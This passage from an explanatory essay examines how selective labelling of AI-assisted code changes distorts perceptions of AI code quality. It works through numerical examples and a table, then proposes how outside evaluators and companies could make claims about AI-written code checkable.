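The sample also doesn't match its description. Kraishan says he included only repositories with at least 100 stars that existed before 2023, but 92.8 percent of the commits came from repositories with fewer than 100 stars, and most came from repositories created in 2023 or later. The findings therefore describe mostly small, new projects. Reactions may be quite different in large projects, where a contributor has to persuade strangers to accept a change.

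### How selective disclosure misleads

Readers can judge AI code only when they know that AI wrote it. If people label good and bad AI code at different rates, the labelled code will give the wrong impression of AI code overall, even if every label is true.

Suppose developers make 100 changes with AI's help, of which 20 are bad. They label a quarter of the good changes and three quarters of the bad ones as AI-assisted. The public then sees 20 good labelled changes and 15 bad ones, and concludes that 43 percent of AI-assisted changes are bad, when the true figure is 20 percent.

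Unlabelled AI changes distort comparisons with human work. Suppose AI and people each make 100 changes, and 20 of each are bad. If 65 of the AI changes are unlabelled, including 5 bad ones, anyone who assumes unlabelled work is human will count 165 human changes with 25 bad ones, or 15 percent. The 35 labelled AI changes include 15 bad ones, or 43 percent, so AI appears almost three times as likely to produce a bad change even though the true rates are equal.

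A company choosing examples for a showcase has an incentive to favor good ones. If 80 of 100 code changes are good and 20 are bad, and the company shows three quarters of the good changes and a quarter of the bad, the public sees 5 bad changes out of 65.

| Which changes become known as AI-assisted | Bad among those | Bad among all the rest, including human work |
|---|---|---|
| Mostly the bad ones | 15 of 35 (43%) | 25 of 165 (15%) |
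| Mostly the good ones | 5 of 65 (8%) | 35 of 135 (26%) |
| One in ten of each | 2 of 10 (20%) | 38 of 190 (20%) |

The last row shows that a low rate of disclosure isn't a problem in itself. If people labelled a random tenth of their AI-assisted changes, the labelled ones would give a fair picture, apart from the uncertainty of a small sample. The picture is distorted when people label bad changes at a different rate from good ones. In the first row, developers are three times as likely to label a bad change as a good one, so the odds that a labelled change is bad are 3:4 instead of 1:4.

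In open-source projects, the AI-assisted changes that get labelled could be worse or better than AI-assisted changes overall. A careless contributor may submit an agent's work without reading it and leave the default signature in place, while a careful one may rewrite the code and commit it by hand. That would make the labelled changes look worse. But where a project has its own disclosure rule, the people who know about it and follow it are probably more careful than average, which would make the labelled changes look better. Researchers would need to know about the unlabelled AI-assisted changes to tell which effect is larger.

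Well-informed people disagree so much about AI coding partly because they see different selections of examples. A maintainer who mainly notices AI when a contribution is terrible and a customer who mainly reads company announcements can both accurately describe what they have seen. More examples of the same kind will make each more confident without bringing their views closer together.

### What outside evaluators could check

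AI companies choose most of what they disclose about their own use of AI. Readers can't verify the companies' figures, whether they come from an interview, a system card or a footnote like the one attached to Anthropic's 80 percent figure.

People with access to the company's records could. Anthropic gave outside evaluators inside access in October 2026, and OpenAI did so in November, in both cases with limits on what the evaluators can publish. If authorship were part of their job, they could check a published share in a few steps:

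1. Read the attribution rule and run it on changes whose origin they already know, as O'Connell did with Windsurf and Cursor.
2. Draw a random sample of merged changes, including ones the system doesn't credit to AI.
3. Compare each one with the agent's session log and, where the log is unclear, ask the engineer.
4. Publish how often the rule was right, and in which direction it was wrong.

The sample needn't be large. If the evaluators checked 400 randomly chosen changes and found that AI had written most of the code in 80 percent of them, the margin of error would be about 4 points either way. Estimating the share of lines written by AI takes more care, because lines in the same change often have the same author, so 400 lines from five changes provide little more information than a sample of five.

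For Anthropic's figure, the evaluators could focus on the lines that the company doesn't attribute to Claude and check how many were written by people.

Access to records helps much less with measuring uplift, because no log exists of the same job done without the agent. Evaluators could check whether a staff survey left out unfavourable answers, or whether people had started working longer hours. To measure uplift, they would need the company to randomly assign some work to be done without AI. The company might find it hard to persuade its staff to do this, given how many developers refused to work without AI in METR's second trial.

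Limits on publication matter less for authorship than for many other subjects, because an evaluator can report its rule for attributing code, the sample size and the error rate without revealing any code. The limits could still do harm if the company can remove the denominator from a reported rate, or hold back an unfavourable result until a newer one replaces it. Evaluators could reduce that risk by announcing in advance what they will measure and when they will report it. They also have some reason to avoid embarrassing the company, because they will want to keep their access.

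### What a checkable claim would state

A claim about AI-written code doesn't need an outside evaluator to be much more useful than most published ones. It should give at least this information:

- The denominator. It should name the repositories and dates, and say whether the count includes tests, documentation, generated files and throwaway scripts.
- The attribution rule. This covers the unit, such as lines or whole changes, and what happens to pasted text, moved code and lines that both a person and a model edited.
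- The human input. For a demonstration, this means the original instructions, every later message, the tests people wrote and any repairs they made by hand.
- The failed runs. One success in one attempt and one success in twenty are very different evidence about what a model can do, even if the finished programs are identical.
- An audited sample. Someone other than the person making the claim should compare randomly chosen cases with the logs and publish the error rate.

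In an invented example, a company might write: "In October, we merged 210,000 lines into our main product, leaving out generated files. Agents wrote 78 percent, people wrote 14 percent, and both edited the other 8 percent. Two outside auditors compared 400 randomly chosen changes with the session logs and agreed with our labels on 386." Readers still wouldn't know whether the lines were worth writing, but they would know what the company had counted and roughly how often its labels were wrong.

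A demonstration needs a different statement, such as "This was the fourth of six runs, and two of the six produced a working program. The operator wrote the tests beforehand, sent 31 messages during the run and fixed one build error by hand." This sounds less impressive than "an agent built this by itself", which is probably one reason such statements are rare, but it would let another team repeat the attempt with the same amount of help.

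How much work disclosure takes depends on when someone starts keeping records. A company that already stores its agents' sessions could produce most of the disclosure from existing data. A developer who kept no logs can't reconstruct the failed attempts a year later, and can honestly claim only that AI helped to an unknown extent.
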